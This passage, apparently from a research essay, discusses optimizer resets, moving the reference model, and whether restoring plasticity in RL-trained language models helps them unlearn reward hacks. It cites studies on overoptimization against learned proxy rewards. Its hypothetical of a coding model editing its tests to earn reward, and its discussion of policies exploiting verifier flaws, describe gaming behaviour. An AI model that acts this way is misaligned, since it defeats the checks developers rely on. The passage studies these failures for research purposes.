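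Resetting Adam's running averages doesn't change the weights, so it erases no knowledge. In deep RL, some agents do this whenever the target network changes. A milder version, Adam-Rel, resets only the optimizer's step count, which keeps information that on-policy methods such as PPO can still use. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer before training on each language and still saw plasticity loss, so stale optimizer statistics can't be the whole cause. Optimizer resets might be more useful after a sudden change in the loss, such as when developers replace the reference model.

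Moalla and colleagues' Proximal Feature Optimization would also erase nothing, because it only limits how far features move in each round.

### Moving the reference model forward

A long run can slow down even though the network remains plastic. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how, in prolonged training, the KL penalty can come to dominate the loss as the policy moves away from the reference model, so updates shrink. The remedy, also used in the prolonged-RL project ProRL, is to reset the reference model periodically, which Ackermann and colleagues later tested. Each reset brings the penalty to zero, and training can continue.

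Moving the reference changes no policy weights, so it doesn't restore plasticity in the strict sense, but it does remove the limit on total drift. If each interval moved the policy the same distance, measured by √KL, in the same direction, the KL from the original model would be nine times as large after three intervals as after one. On the RL curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, the gold reward returns to its starting level at 2.7 times the distance of its peak. A policy that reached the peak in the first interval would therefore be worse than the original model by the end of the third. *Scaling Up RL* itself credits the KL penalty with reducing overfitting to spurious rewards, and moving the reference weakens that protection.

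Resetting the reference has looked better in experiments that measure the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets usually raised the gold reward, and that longer intervals between resets gave more gold reward at a given KL. They suggest that the penalty keeps the policy near a good region found in the previous interval. PPO's limit on each round of updates works somewhat like a reference that moves every round. Gao and colleagues found that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty for moving away from the original policy, though they did not know why.

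### Can a more plastic policy unlearn a hack?

One argument for these remedies is that they could help a policy unlearn a reward hack. Suppose a coding model edits its tests, and developers notice and fix the verifier so that this is no longer rewarded. If the policy has become too certain, or its network no longer learns well, the model might keep editing tests for a long time. Restoring plasticity should then help it stop sooner.

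However, the optimizer responds only to the proxy reward, so a policy that learns faster can find and exploit any remaining flaw in the verifier sooner. Moya and colleagues' small model adopted a hack almost completely after only 20 rounds of GRPO, so it evidently had enough plasticity to hack.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence because its experiments changed the reward during training and also measured a gold reward. The researchers trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new pairs of the policy's answers. The researchers trained a much smaller proxy on these labels, then used PPO to optimize the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps. They started each round from the original supervised model, the latest policy, or an average of the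 weights at the start and end of the previous round.

Restarting from the supervised model was robust, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies trained from the other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even though the later reward models were more accurate. This fits the argument that policies have trouble unlearning hacks, but it doesn't show that they had lost plasticity, because restarting removes both the learned hack and any damage to the network. Wolf and colleagues also warn that a policy continued from earlier rounds may have too little entropy left to improve. If a policy hacks on 99% of its attempts, a group of eight answers has only about an 8% chance of including one without the hack for RL to reinforce.

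Better reward models also helped. Overoptimization generally decreased over the rounds, and training each new reward model on all the preference data collected so far greatly improved the gold reward. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method tested.

Most studies of remedies for language models can't settle the argument, because they don't compare a flawed proxy with the true reward.

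| Remedy | Study | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting or averaging the policy between rounds | Wolf and colleagues | Gold reward under a learned proxy |
| Moving the reference model | Ackermann and colleagues | Gold reward under a learned proxy |
| Rejuvenation | Liu and colleagues | Benchmark scores |
| LoRR | Liu and colleagues | Benchmark scores and dormant units |
| Rollback after entropy collapse | Tai and colleagues | Benchmark scores |

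LoRR comes close to testing whether resets reduce overoptimization, since its training pairs depend on a learned reward model and its test questions have correct answers. But the paper doesn't show how the proxy reward and accuracy changed together, so we can't rule out that the resets improved learning in some other way.

Methods that return to the base weights may restore plasticity, but they also undo part of what the policy learned, and a test should separate these effects. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, a few hacks in the supervised data were enough to lead to widespread hacking later. Averaging with the base model before RL starts might weaken that initial tendency and prevent some of the hacking.

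Plasticity injection would allow a cleaner test, because it adds fresh weights without changing the policy's answers. Researchers could train a policy until it adopts a planted hack, correct the verifier, and compare recovery with and without the new weights. If rigidity preserves hacks, the new weights should speed up recovery. To test whether plasticity also helps the policy exploit its reward, they could add the weights before the hack takes over and leave the verifier flawed. If it does, hacking should spread sooner. A third group of policies, with weights averaged partway back to the base model, would show how much of the benefit comes from removing the hack itself.
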